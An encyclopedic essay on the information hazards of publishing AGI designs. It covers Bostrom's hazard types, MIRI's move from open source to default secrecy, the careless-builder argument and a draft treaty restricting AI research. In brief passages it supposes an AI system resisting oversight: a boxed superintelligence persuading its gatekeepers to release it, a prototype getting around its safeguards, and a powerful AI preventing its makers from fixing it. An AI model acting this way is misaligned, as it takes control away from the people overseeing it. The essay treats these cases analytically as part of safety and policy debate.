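# Information hazards of openly publishing AGI designs and techniques

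## What an information hazard is, and which kinds a published AGI design carries

An information hazard is a risk that true information will cause harm by spreading. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined the term and sorted such hazards into types in *Information Hazards* (2011), and AI researchers have since used his vocabulary to argue about what to publish. One long-running argument concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do the full range of intellectual work that people do. A group that finds out how to build an AGI, or an important part of one, has to decide whom to tell.

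If a project publishes its AGI design, critics can look for the flaw that would make it dangerous and warn the builders or the public before anyone runs the system. But careless builders can also run the system themselves. These are groups that would run a dangerous system without adequate safety work, and they may have bad intentions or just be in a hurry. Goertzel and Pitt, who were building an AGI in the open and leaned towards doing so, described a similar trade-off in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (2012). Openness lets the world's collective intelligence take part, but it also lets unscrupulous people take the concepts and tools and finish the work in private. They thought nobody could weigh the two effects rigorously, because the comparison depends on too many assumptions.

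Narrow AI handles a single domain, such as chess. In *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) expect an AGI to perform at or above the human level across a wide variety of domains, including novel ones. Eliezer Yudkowsky introduced the term "Friendly AI" in 2001 for an advanced AI whose goals reliably benefit humans, but in 2012 Goertzel and Pitt could still find no precise specification of it. In 2000, Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute, a research non-profit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI (2013) said it changed its name to avoid confusion with Singularity University, which had just bought the institute's conference. According to his website, Ben Goertzel co-founded OpenCog, an open-source AGI project, in 2008.

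### What there is to publish

"Publishing an AGI design" can mean releasing anything from one sentence to a file that runs. These releases differ in how much work they leave for the reader.

| What a group releases | What the reader gets | What a builder must still supply |
|---|---|---|
| The fact that something works | Knowledge that the goal is within reach | The idea, and everything after it |
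| An idea | The general approach | A working method and the engineering |
| A technique | One reusable method that fits into many designs | The rest of the system |
| A design | The plan of a whole system: its architecture, training procedure and goals | Code, training data, computing power |
| Code | The plan in a form that a computer can execute | Training data, computing power |
| Weights | The learned numbers that make a trained model run | Hardware to run it on |

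The order only roughly follows increasing danger. Someone who obtains a set of weights has one model, whereas a good technique improves every system that uses it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) discusses "algorithmic secrets" separately from weights. These secrets could let developers train powerful models with fewer resources, or could unlock new capabilities, and the paper suggests that securing them gets less attention than securing weights.

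Few researchers disclose everything about their work. According to *The tension between openness and prudence in AI research* (2019), even under ordinary academic norms they often leave out some of the models, data and source code needed for a straightforward replication, and they choose which results to promote in the media. Withholding part of a design is therefore less of a break with custom than it sounds, and the main disagreement is over which parts to withhold and why.

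A group cannot take back what it has released. *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research* (Ovadya and Whittlestone, 2019) calls this the access ratchet, meaning that access to a technology can widen but generally doesn't narrow again. A group that holds a paper back this year, however, can still publish it next year. This asymmetry is some reason to hesitate before publishing, but it doesn't settle how long to wait, and delay has a downside if critics would have caught a mistake in the meantime.

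### The definition and the six modes of transfer

Bostrom defines an information hazard as a risk arising from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that "may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". A published AGI method mostly enables harm rather than causing it directly, since the text hurts nobody until someone builds from it. The definition excludes false information, so a paper whose method doesn't work carries no information hazard of this sort. Because possible spread is enough, a design in a laboratory's private files already carries a hazard, since an employee may leave with it or a thief may copy it. Bostrom's 2009 draft, *Information Hazards*, already has the definition in the same words as the later journal article, together with the modes of transfer that follow.

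Whether information is hazardous depends on whose harm is counted. Bostrom's example is a criminal whose whereabouts someone may report to the police. The criminal faces an information hazard, but the report may be good for everyone else. Similarly, when a company loses its lead because a rival read its paper, the public may be better off, worse off or unaffected. A company that calls a paper hazardous may mean only that it is hazardous to the company.

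Bostrom then distinguishes six modes of information transfer. A *data hazard* comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. An *idea hazard* comes from a general idea, without the details. The thought of using fission to make a bomb, he writes, may be "all the guidance a suitably prepared developer requires". He adds that merely demonstrating that a bomb is possible makes it more likely that someone else will try to build one and succeed.

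An *attention hazard* arises when someone points out which ideas or data are especially potent, even if all of them are already in the open literature. There are countless ways to do harm, most of them ineffective, so an adversary has to search for an effective one, and anyone who narrows that search helps the adversary. In Bostrom's example, experts who concentrate publicly on defence against viral attacks may signal that viruses are a more promising weapon than explosives.

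Bostrom warns that readers easily overlook the remaining modes. A *template hazard* comes from an example that others can imitate even if no one has written it down, such as how a firm organises its work. A rival could learn a lot about AGI development from how a successful laboratory divides its staff and orders its experiments. A *signaling hazard* arises when communicating something also reveals information about the sender. A group that publishes one strong result reveals that it is probably well ahead in private. Bostrom applies the category to subjects that attract cranks, where the best researchers may stay away to protect their reputations and leave important work undone. An *evocation hazard* comes from how information is presented, because a vivid description can trigger states of mind that a dry one does not. A filmed demonstration of an AGI prototype might start a rush that a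 page of figures would not.

Most levels of publication fit clearly under either data or ideas. Code, weights and a detailed design are data. The bare fact that something works is an idea, because Bostrom classes demonstrations as ideas. Techniques are harder to classify. A technique that can be explained in a couple of sentences spreads as an idea, and no security system will contain it once people start discussing it at conferences. If a technique works only with the right settings and a long list of things to avoid, it is more like data.

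Ovadya and Whittlestone, writing about software that fabricates voices, faces and text, loosely adapted these types to machine learning and arranged them by the skill of the person misusing them. Their *product hazard* is software that someone with minimal technical ability can use directly for harm. A data hazard helps people who have some technical ability but no access to first-rate researchers, and an attention hazard helps people who hadn't realised the technology would be useful to them. They leave out idea hazards. This makes sense where the typical culprit is a phone scammer, but it suits AGI less well, because a group able to build one presumably already has capable researchers, who come close to the prepared developer for whom the idea may be enough.

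### Enemies, competitors and accidents

Bostrom also classifies hazards by the kind of harm they lead to. He uses this classification alongside the six modes, so a single leak has both a mode and an effect. Much of the list concerns harms such as spoiled film endings and embarrassment, but four of its types matter for AGI.

An *enemy hazard* exists when information strengthens someone who may want to hurt us. The hazard depends on which side gains more. Bostrom suggests that the United States might refrain from developing electromagnetic pulse weapons because it relies so heavily on electronics that its adversaries would benefit from them disproportionately. A *competitiveness hazard* exists when information strengthens a competitor, even if nobody means any harm. For example, a better-informed applicant gets a job, which leaves another applicant worse off. Theft of a firm's intellectual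 property is a special case of this hazard.

The careless builder fits neither type well and belongs under *development hazard*, the risk that progress in a field creates capabilities with bad consequences, whoever the rivals are. A university group that copies a published design, misjudges it and loses control of it is nobody's enemy, and may not be competing with anyone. Bostrom calls a hazard adversarial if the technology is dangerous because it would strengthen a particular opponent, and a development hazard if the technology is likely to cause some severe accident or lends itself to abuse by a wide range of people and states. He concedes that the line is vague and that one technology can fall on both sides. His main example is basic research on particles and quanta, which many physicists did for the joy of discovery and which laid the foundations for the weapons that killed perhaps 200,000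 people in Hiroshima and Nagasaki. He adds that a development hazard doesn't by itself make a development bad on balance. Advances in medicine and farming that save infants carry one too, since they may contribute to overpopulation.

Bostrom's typology treats the risks of AI like those of any other potentially dangerous technological development, so a published AGI design is chiefly a development hazard. It is also an enemy or competitiveness hazard if a particular adversary or rival stands to gain from it. Bostrom has a separate type called *artificial intelligence hazard*, but it mostly doesn't cover published designs. He uses that label for a threat that comes from the cognitive sophistication of a running program, such as a superintelligence that can communicate only through a text interface and talks its human gatekeepers into letting it out. In that scenario the harm comes from what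 the system does, whether or not anyone has read a paper. His summary table lists this type under hazards from information systems, but in the text he declines to count it there except in special cases, such as a computer virus that infects an AI's operating system.

The distinction matters because current usage has drifted toward misuse. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) defines information-hazard risk as the release of material that could meaningfully increase the capability for misuse. That definition covers terrorists and hostile states but, read strictly, leaves out a well-meaning group that has an accident. For AGI, accidents may be the larger worry. Sotala and Yampolskiy concentrate on systems that behave in harmful and unexpected ways despite their owners' benign intentions. A publication policy that screens only for misuse would let through a paper whose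 main danger is that well-meaning people will use it and accidentally cause harm.

The fourth type, a *norm hazard*, arises when information could upset the expectations that sustain a useful social norm. Bostrom's example is corruption. Honesty benefits people when most others are honest but puts them at a disadvantage when most are corrupt, so true information about how others behave can tip an honest society into corruption. Caution among AGI developers could be fragile in the same way. Suppose several laboratories delay risky work because each believes that the others do. Accurate news that one of them has stopped delaying could end the arrangement, even if the news contains nothing technical. At the end of his paper, Bostrom also uses the idea of norm hazard in a way that favours publishing.

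### One imagined paper

Suppose a small laboratory announces a program that improves itself. The program proposes changes to its own training procedure, tries each one on a small copy of itself and keeps the ones that help. After some weeks it outperforms every system the laboratory's staff have built by hand. The laboratory publishes a paper and the code, and newspapers report on it.

The paper's main result is that self-improvement of this kind works. Demonstrating this would be an idea hazard even if the paper contained nothing else. Groups that had dismissed the approach as a dead end now know it isn't one, and their managers will find it easier to approve the expense. The central idea, to test changes on copies and keep the best ones, is an idea hazard in the ordinary sense, since a visitor to the laboratory could remember it and use it elsewhere. The code is a data hazard. It spares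 imitators the failed attempts that took up most of the laboratory's time, and it makes the system feasible for groups that could never have worked out the details themselves.

The newspaper stories are an attention hazard because they show a careless builder which method to try out of hundreds of published ones, most of which lead nowhere. They are a hazard even though they contain no technical information and the idea of a self-improving program was familiar long before this paper.

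When information hazards are classified by their effect, the type of hazard a paper poses depends on who uses it. If a hostile government uses the method to build weapons, the paper posed an enemy hazard. If a rival company uses it to win customers, the paper posed a competitiveness hazard to the laboratory that published it, though nobody else may lose anything. If a student group runs the code without the laboratory's safeguards, the paper posed a development hazard.

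Critics would most want the paper to include a candid section on what went wrong in testing, including which safeguards the program got around and how the researchers elicited its most dangerous abilities. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) warns that such elicitation techniques could help a bad actor draw dangerous capabilities out of a similar model, especially if the techniques took creativity, expert knowledge or long experiment to find. As Bostrom points out about viral defence, the better defenders identify weak spots, the more useful their findings are to an attacker. So a paper generally can't give critics what they need while withholding what would help careless builders, although some omissions will hurt critics much less than others. For example, critics can probably do without the weights more easily than without the failure report.

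A review of this paper alone could also miss the hazard. Ovadya and Whittlestone describe a composition problem, in which two pieces of research that seem harmless separately are dangerous together. If the imagined program needs so much computing power that few people can run it, a reviewer might approve the paper. If a second laboratory then publishes, for unrelated purposes, a way to test small copies of a model with little computing power, the first paper becomes dangerous a year after it came out.

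### Why a bigger lead may leak faster

A laboratory that lets others copy its older work may not be able to stay ahead by doing research faster. Bostrom considers this strategy in military research, where a leading country's discoveries leak because spies take blueprints or the enemy watches new tactics and imitates them. A wider lead may leak faster. In his most extreme version, weapons come in generations, and no country can keep secret more than about one generation beyond its enemy's level. Faster research then gives both sides more advanced weapons sooner without widening the lead, perhaps to the point where wars become more destructive.

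Bostrom gives no equations, but the argument is easy to write down, and doing so shows how much turns on the shape of the leak. Let L be the lead, counted in steps of progress. The leader gains r steps a year through research, the follower gains s steps a year through its own research, and a further λ(L) steps a year leak across to the follower. The lead then changes at the rate

dL/dt = r − s − λ(L)

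and it settles where λ(L) = r − s. If leakage is simply proportional to the gap, λ(L) = kL, the lead settles at (r − s)/k. Take r = 4, s = 1 and k = 0.5, figures chosen only for illustration. The lead is then 6 steps. If the leader doubles its pace to r = 8, the lead grows to 14 steps, so in this version faster research does widen it.

A laboratory that wants time for safety work, however, cares about lead time, the interval between one group's having a technique and others' having it. Once the lead has settled, both sides advance at r steps a year, so the lead time is L/r. This is a year and a half before the leader speeds up and a year and nine months afterwards, so doubling the pace of the whole field adds only three months. However fast the leader goes, the lead time stays below 1/k, which is two years here. Under Bostrom's one-generation ceiling, the lead time halves, because the lead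 stays at one generation while generations pass twice as fast.

Bostrom concludes that a leader may do best to push the frontier "at the slowest possible pace" that still keeps an acceptable lead. He restricts this to a country that is far ahead and faces little serious threat, so it offers no particular guidance for an AGI laboratory with a rival close behind. A laboratory that accepts the argument has a reason to do less frontier research, or to do it more slowly, but not to publish, because open publication would remove whatever lead it has. The argument does undermine a common justification for haste, that a careful group must race ahead in secret to have spare time later.

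Bostrom's companion argument transfers less easily to AGI. He reasons that if there is a limit to what can be invented, the leader will eventually reach it and the rest will catch up, so slower progress makes the lead last longer. He suggests that the hydrogen bomb may have been close to that limit for weapons of deterrence. But Sotala and Yampolskiy mention that AGI could give overwhelming military, economic or political power to whoever controls it. If that is right, the first group to develop AGI might gain a decisive advantage before anyone catches up, and a leader would lose little by reaching the limit early.

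### When suppression backfires

Secrecy can also draw attention to an idea, because an adversary who discovers that somebody is trying to conceal it may infer that it is valuable and put more effort into it. Bostrom's example is Peter Wright's *Spycatcher*, a book he considers rather dull, which became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

We can't tell from one bestseller how often this happens, especially since nobody can cite the books that a government suppressed successfully. Bostrom claims that *clumsy* attempts often backfire, and an attempt can backfire this way only if the adversary notices it. Suppose the imagined laboratory had announced its self-improving program and then declared the code too dangerous to release. It would have withheld the data but confirmed the two things a careless builder most wants to know, that the method works and that the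 people closest to it think it is powerful. A laboratory that never mentioned the program would have revealed neither, but it would also have had no outside critics.

Public warnings raise the same difficulty. Ovadya and Whittlestone note that the remedies for different hazards can conflict. Researchers can reduce the attention hazard of voice cloning by saying little to journalists about how criminals might use it. Yet some public concern may be necessary before telephone companies make numbers harder to fake or online platforms invest in detecting cloned voices. People who warn about AGI face a similar conflict, because they can't persuade a government that a line of research is dangerous without drawing attention to it.

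### What Bostrom leaves open

Bostrom catalogues possible harms but says he will not try to determine how common or serious they are, or how they compare with the benefits of information. He says both would be needed before reaching a view on policy. Finding several of his hazards in a paper therefore does not show that it should not be published, especially since almost any important paper would contain some by his standards.

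Bostrom writes that in many cases the best response to an information hazard is "no response", which means carrying on as though the hazard did not exist. The benefits of information may be so large that society still invests too little in finding and spreading it, even after counting every hazard. When a response is necessary, there are alternatives to censorship and secrecy, such as putting less money into a line of research. If the danger lies in partial information, the remedy may be to supply more information. A plausible example is a builder who has read about a powerful training method but not about the ways it fails. Bostrom also notes that restrictions on information have often served special interests, and he quotes the essayist Arthur Kantrowitz on the status that insiders gain from secrets.

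Later work has sometimes cited Bostrom's paper for claims it does not make. *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (2025) advises researchers who believe they have built a conscious system not to publish its full technical details, because people who might mistreat the system could then replicate it. This is a straightforward application of data hazard, though unusually the potential victim is the AI. But the same work also cites Bostrom for the claim that in some areas the information hazards are so great that nobody should do the research at all. Bostrom does not assert this. He comes closest when he writes that some knowledge should "perhaps even be actively impeded", but he presents this as something a person might conclude if they adopted one of two opposed policies.

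One policy Bostrom considers is for society to take the harms of knowledge seriously, stop treating the pursuit of truth as good without qualification, and decide field by field what to promote, leave alone or obstruct. Scholars tend to think their own field deserves support, so outsiders would have to join in the decision, and democratic preferences would have more influence over the direction of research. The opposite policy is to keep inquiry free. Its supporters can accept that true information is sometimes harmful and still think that attempts to control research do more damage than the research does. They may also hope that new technology will make everyone, including those who do the watching, so easy to observe that the worst misuses become impossible. Bostrom thinks it is far from trivial to say which policy is better, and he does not choose between them. He wrote specifically about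 openness in AI development only in a later paper.

He does suggest what may be the strongest reason for uncompromising free inquiry, and it is itself an information hazard. Norms of seeking and reporting the truth are valuable and fragile. They hold partly because people expect each other to keep them, and they could give way if scholars allowed themselves convenient exceptions or too readily excused other people's. On this view, withholding an AGI paper forgoes criticism of the work and also sets a precedent that could make the next group less willing to report its results, perhaps for worse reasons.

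## The case for withholding: the Singularity Institute from open source to secrecy

The Singularity Institute grew out of a plan to build AI in the open. On 1 January 2000, about half a year before the Institute existed, Yudkowsky (2000) told a mailing list in *SITE: The Plan to Singularity* that he wanted to use open-source AI development to start an AI industry and reach the Singularity (the creation of greater-than-human intelligence). Over the next quarter of a century, he and his colleagues moved to private development, then to deciding case by case whether to publish results, then to keeping most results private. The organisation now wants governments to stop anyone from publishing certain kinds of AI research. Its reasons changed along the way, and Yudkowsky did not at first cite the worry that careless builders might use what they read.

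### The open-source plan

Yudkowsky's *The Plan to Singularity* (2000) centred on a "seed AI", a program that starts out less intelligent than a human and keeps redesigning itself until it is more intelligent. He thought a mind was too complex for any single project with realistic funding to write. He argued that every brilliant idea uses up resources in a closed project, because the same few people have to implement it, but attracts more programmers to an open one. He wanted volunteers to build the core architecture, as they had built Linux, and companies to build products on top of it, beginning with tools that help programmers find bugs.

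He was in a hurry because he thought nanotechnology was the technology most likely to wipe out the human race, and he wanted a seed AI to exist first. His target was 2010, though he preferred 2005. If the main danger is that AI arrives too late, there is little reason to worry that strangers will use the code to build it sooner.

Yudkowsky also told his supporters to be ready to oppose regulation of AI development, and to evade it if it passed. He said a few plausible laws could force the project to move to Australia or China, but saw no need to be more specific. He was avoiding what Bostrom later called an attention hazard, treating legislators as adversaries whose attention he didn't want to draw to those laws.

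The open-source plan did not last long. In a note added after the Institute's founding in July 2000, Yudkowsky wrote that the Institute did not currently plan to use an open-source method and that a private research team would design the seed AI. He explained that he now understood seed AI better and thought it might take fewer resources than he had expected. He still considered the old strategy a valid fallback if the problem turned out to be harder.

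In July 2001 someone on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for enthusiasts of radical technological change, asked why the Institute had no project on SourceForge, a site where volunteers collaborated on open-source software, and whether open-sourcing the work would be bad from the Institute's point of view. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Re: question for the singularity institute people*, replied that the Institute might open-source tools that others could use, and planned to do so with at least one. He did not name the tool, but it was probably Flare, a programming language he had described as a component of the original plan. The AI itself, he wrote, didn't seem suitable. He argued that open source works best when people already understand what they are building, as with Linux, which was not the first version of Unix. An open-source project is also hard to start without running code that does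 something impressive, and a general intelligence might need a great deal of code before it did anything at all. Finally, open source suits loosely coordinated volunteers, while an AI would probably need a very tightly knit team, especially at the beginning.

All of these reasons concern engineering, although the questioner had given Yudkowsky an obvious chance to mention danger. Most of them would no longer apply once somebody had built a working AGI, because other programmers could then study it and start from working code. That is also when a careless builder would have the most to gain from the code, so a lasting argument for secrecy needs a different basis.

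### Deciding case by case

In 2011 the Singularity Institute officially intended to publish more. Its *Strategic Plan* (2011) lists public-facing research first among the top priorities for 2011 and 2012. According to the plan, publishing this research would directly advance the Institute's mission and improve its credibility, which would help it raise money and work with the most talented researchers. The Institute also promised to publish audited accounts, a conflict-of-interest policy and a whistleblower policy. The plan does not mention withholding research.

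Luke Muehlhauser was executive director from 2011 to 2015, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, and the organisation turned from public outreach towards the mathematics of Friendly AI in 2013. Around the beginning of that year, a staff member answered questions about secrecy in an online discussion. They wrote that the Institute had to decide case by case, and was about to hold a meeting with Yudkowsky and a few others on whether to publish one particular piece of research. It would discuss low-risk questions in public, and would try to get to know the leading AGI researchers and share safety work with them while staying wary of information hazards. Asked why the Institute's own AGI design should be ahead of everyone else's, the staff member replied that it probably wouldn't be.

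An organisation that expects to be behind has less reason to fear that others will copy its whole design. But it may still have a technique that a leading group lacks, so it has reason to judge each result separately. The Institute applied this caution to some very abstract work. In Nate Soares's *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* (2018), board member Anna Salamon recalled that the group had tried "paranoidly" to make sure logical induction wasn't dangerous before releasing it. She noted that logical induction, a method for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements, involved no practical engineering. She said the group had done something similar with an even more extreme example, timeless decision theory, which is Yudkowsky's account of rational choice.

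In the same period Kaj Sotala, who co-wrote *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, wrote a short history of scientists who had worried about the consequences of their discoveries. He argued against what he saw as the usual attitude, that scientists should share everything as widely as possible and bear no responsibility for how others use it. Some of the scientists he profiled hid or destroyed their research. Others kept working in public and tried to reduce the harm by studying the causes of war, campaigning against the use of a technology, calling for temporary moratoriums, helping to write voluntary guidelines or looking for medical uses of what they had found. Sotala concluded only that more researchers should consider the broader consequences of their work. His examples couldn't have supported a much stronger conclusion, because a scientist who destroys his notes doesn't find out how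 long he delayed the discovery.

One reader accused the Institute of using secret dangerous knowledge as an excuse for having published so little. The reply was that this complaint would be fairer if Sotala had profiled only scientists who hid their work, and that the history, applied to AI, could equally support choosing safer architectures, seeking reasonable regulation or warning colleagues about specific risks. Whether to keep research secret was, on this account, still an open question. This is a good defence of Sotala's essay, but it doesn't answer the accusation against the Institute.

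In another discussion, a critic imagined a potential donor's reaction to a team with few established researchers that asked for money to build an AI, then said its progress was too dangerous to show. Someone else added that if the Institute really were a group of outsiders philosophising about AI, its best strategy would be to claim that its research was too dangerous to publish. This objection is difficult to rebut because outsiders cannot tell whether a group is withholding dangerous results or has no results at all.

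The Institute's partial answer was to disclose other information. A staff member listed monthly progress reports, tax filings, the strategic plan and a new paper setting out the Institute's main arguments in academic form, and admitted that the Institute had started with almost no transparency. The same person opposed publishing board minutes, partly because the Institute would have to spend a lot of time explaining the logic behind each decision. Donors could use these disclosures to see what the Institute was doing with its money, but not to judge research they hadn't seen.

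The critics also wanted to find the Institute's mistakes. One feared that a team would prove an AGI design safe and then discover that the proof was wrong or had formalised the wrong notion of safety. Cryptographers still make both kinds of error after decades of practice, and this critic expected proofs of Friendliness to be much harder. A defender of the project answered that the point of assembling a small, careful team was to have people who would abandon a line of research they couldn't show to be safe. The critic wanted the Institute to publish its strategic reasoning so that outsiders could check it. The staff member replied that an hour with each of two well-informed researchers would improve the Institute's thinking more than four hours spent writing for passers-by.

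There was some evidence against this. As the critic pointed out, public discussion of decision theory on LessWrong, the Institute's online forum, had produced real progress, and the Institute had later recruited some of the participants as research associates. The staff member thought decision theory was a special case, since most people in the field can agree on when somebody has a result, whereas nobody may know for years whether a strategy was good. If that is right, outside critics are most useful on technical work, but the Institute was most reluctant to show them its technical work on AGI.

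### Nondisclosed by default

In November 2018 the organisation, by then called MIRI, replaced case-by-case decisions with a presumption of secrecy. Soares, its executive director, called the policy "nondisclosed-by-default". MIRI would keep most of its results "internal-only" unless it explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific safety benefit from the release.

The policy covered most of MIRI's research, including a programme begun in 2017. The programme aimed partly to find new foundations for optimisation that would be transparent and easy to align from the start, as an alternative to gradient descent, the procedure that repeatedly adjusts a neural network's numbers to reduce its errors. Soares described MIRI's work as "deconfusion", meaning learning to think about a topic without accidentally talking nonsense.

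Soares used two comparisons to explain why deconfusion might be hazardous. Interval arithmetic is a way of calculating with an upper and a lower bound in place of a single number. It shows how large rounding errors could be but does nothing to speed up computations, so its discoverer could safely publish it. Probability theory can't classify pictures of cats on its own, yet it was central to how researchers discovered machine learning. Soares could not tell in advance whether MIRI's insights would be more like interval arithmetic or probability theory. He concluded that MIRI should delay releases, potentially for a very long time, because it can take years to see where an insight leads.

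Soares also saw that the danger depends on how soon AGI arrives. If existing deep learning was already close to AGI, new foundations would have little time to influence capabilities research, and MIRI's secrecy would protect against very little. People at MIRI disagreed about how likely this was, and he did not want a policy that was safe only if AGI was near.

Most of his other reasons concerned speed. MIRI's researchers reported that they shied away from ideas whose consequences for capabilities they hadn't yet examined, and that they thought more freely at retreats where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside the group. The new policy let them have an idea before asking whether it was safe to share. Soares also thought outsiders would gain little from half-formed work. He compared it to Michael Faraday's laboratory notebooks, which most physicists could ignore until James Clerk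 Maxwell turned their contents into a few equations. These reasons are closer to Yudkowsky's reasons from 2001 than to any argument about careless builders, since a tight-knit team might prefer privacy even if its research could not hurt anyone. The evidence for them is what MIRI's researchers, including Soares, said about how they felt.

Soares expected the policy to have substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to attract and evaluate new researchers because it would have fewer chances to try out collaborations. It would get less feedback from visitors and outside scientists, and researchers elsewhere would lose insights that might have helped them. Prospective donors would find it harder to tell whether the work deserved support. Keeping secrets would also create social and logistical difficulties. Soares hoped to offset some of the damage to hiring and was not very worried about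 the loss to other researchers, but he thought MIRI would probably bear the other drawbacks in full. MIRI had not adopted the policy years earlier because it needed outreach and money more at that time.

According to Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent*, MIRI was the first prominent organisation of its kind to stop openly publishing all its findings. OpenAI had already written in its charter that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its own publishing. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told Axios that MIRI's decision would be useful if only because it would generate data about its consequences.

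Two years later, in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares reported that the non-public research he had been most excited about had "largely failed", in the sense that neither he nor Yudkowsky still had enough hope in it to make it their main focus. He did not know whether to blame MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or flaws in the underlying theory. He did not list secrecy as a possible cause, though it could have contributed to some of these problems. Outside reviewers might have noticed a flaw in the theory in 2018, or they might have misunderstood the work and wasted everybody's time. Outsiders can't tell whether secrecy hurt the research without seeing it.

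The feared loss of funding did not obviously happen, at least at first. MIRI received $4.38 million from the foundation Open Philanthropy in 2020 and felt secure enough to skip its usual winter fundraiser. Unlike most small donors, however, a large foundation can ask for a private explanation. MIRI continued to publish some theoretical work, including new frameworks for describing agents and reasoning under uncertainty, but warned that its public research was not representative of its research as a whole. It later decided that policy and communications would probably take priority over research.

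### The argument from careless builders

The hazard that Soares described is one strand of a more general argument, which does not depend on anything about MIRI. The argument has four premises:

1. Building an AGI that works is easier than building one that reliably benefits humans, so a group that skips the safety work will tend to finish first.
2. Once someone has published a design or a technique, careless builders can use it, and nobody can take it back.
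3. Of all the groups able to use it, at least one will do so without adequate safety work.
4. One careless success is enough to cause a catastrophe that more careful builders cannot repair afterwards.

If these are all true, a group that discovers a powerful design has a strong reason to keep it private until the safety work is done, even if nearly everyone who would read the paper is responsible. That reason gets stronger as the number of capable readers grows, though how fast depends on assumptions about how many builders there are and how they behave.

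The blogger Scott Alexander (2015), in *Should AI Be Open?*, made most of this argument in response to the founding of OpenAI, which had promised to make its work available to everyone. An interviewer had asked OpenAI's co-chairs, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, whether they would be empowering a "Dr. Evil". Alexander thought this was the wrong worry, because having anyone in control of the first superintelligence would be better than he expected. He proposed a race between Dr. Good, who will test his AI for as long as it takes, and Dr. Amoral, who doesn't worry about safety and wants to finish first. Dr. Amoral wins any fair race because he has less to do. Dr. Good hopes the best researchers will join his team and give him a lead, but he loses that lead if he posts his results on the internet. Alexander wrote that open publication lets the most careless person in the world set the speed of AI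 research.

He illustrated the danger with an invented history of the 1920s. Well-meaning elites fear that one country will monopolise the atomic bomb, so they develop one that anyone can make from Model T Ford parts, and they post instructions to every household. A bomb assembled slightly wrong destroys a hemisphere. The fable captures the worry about accidents well because nobody in it has to be malicious. But a sceptic would dispute its premises that the ingredients are cheap and that a single mistake can't be contained.

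Alexander defended the second of these assumptions by arguing for a "hard takeoff", a sudden jump from weak AI to vastly superhuman AI. Evolution took about twenty million years to get from cows to hominids with spears, he wrote, but only tens of thousands more to get from there to people with nuclear weapons. So most of the practically important differences in intelligence may lie within a narrow range, which an AI could cross quickly. The comparison is suggestive, but much of the later progress came from people accumulating knowledge and passing it on, and an AI might also need time for that. Alexander conceded that if AI progresses slowly and is easy to control, there will be many roughly equal systems, and OpenAI's approach will make the most sense. Altman had said that many AIs could stop the occasional bad actor. If takeoff is slow, Altman might be right, and one careless success would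 not be enough.

The premise that capability is easier than safety rests partly on the fact that testing a system takes longer than not testing it. But Dr. Amoral also wants an AI that does what he intends, and he can't sell one that doesn't, so some safety work is in his interest. The premise therefore also requires that an AI can appear to work well enough to use while still having a fatal flaw. Alexander believed this because a system more powerful than its makers might prevent them from fixing it after it fails. People can patch ordinary software, as Google quietly does when Google Maps sends a driver towards a cliff.

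Some people at OpenAI accepted much of the argument. In a passage that Willison reproduced on his blog, co-founder Ilya Sutskever reasoned that if takeoff is hard and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, then open-sourcing everything makes it easy for someone unscrupulous with an overwhelming amount of hardware to build unsafe AI. He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He still thought that sharing everything was the right strategy in the short term, and possibly the medium term, because it helped with recruitment, which MIRI expected its own secrecy to hurt. His reference to hardware also narrows the third premise, since a published design is of little use to a careless builder who can't afford to run it.

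Publication may also make builders more careless. *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* argues that by sharing its results, OpenAI makes it easier for others to compete closely with DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and that close competition gives everyone a reason to hurry.

Alexander was less sympathetic to the opposite fear, that secrecy would give too much power to whoever kept the secret. He expected governments to break up a company that monopolised AI, and thought that even a corporate takeover of the world would be far less bad than extinction. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard replied, in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, that a fast takeoff is unlikely and that governments could detect and stop secret AI systems if the public demanded transparency.

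The conclusion also assumes, beyond the four premises, that withholding will delay careless builders long enough for careful ones to finish. This will fail if the careless builders steal the design or think of it themselves. Alexander's own example is mixed on this point. He observed that the United States let the Soviet Union steal its nuclear schematics and that things still turned out "pretty okay". Physicists' attempts to withhold fission research from publication in 1939 and 1940 also bear on how long such a policy can delay others.

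### Asking governments to do it

One organisation's decision to withhold its research does not bind anyone else. The members of MIRI's Technical Governance Team think the same is true of countries. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that if the United States paused alone, it might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. They propose a treaty, led by the United States and China, that would restrict both AI training and AI research. The treaty is meant to prevent artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, but they want to halt progress earlier, before anyone builds an AGI that could automate AI research. A conference version of the proposal appeared in July 2026.

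The rules on research are in Article VIII of the draft. It restricts only research that would materially advance towards superintelligence or make the treaty harder to verify, and it names four areas:

- better methods of training general-purpose AI, if they would significantly raise its capabilities towards superintelligence or dramatically cut the computing power it needs
- methods of training across scattered computers that would let someone build superintelligence outside monitored facilities, and methods designed to evade the treaty's limits on computing
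- advances in the manufacture of AI chips or their components
- designs for more powerful or more efficient AI chips

Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or climate modelling, would remain legal as long as it did not advance general cognitive abilities. An international technical body would sort restricted research into two classes. Governments would have to monitor "Controlled" research and let the body review it. They would have to prevent "Banned" research, and they could not assist, encourage or share it. For Banned research only, the draft lists publishing and teaching among the forbidden forms of help, alongside funding, hosting and supervising. The technical body would set the line between the classes and could move it as the field changed.

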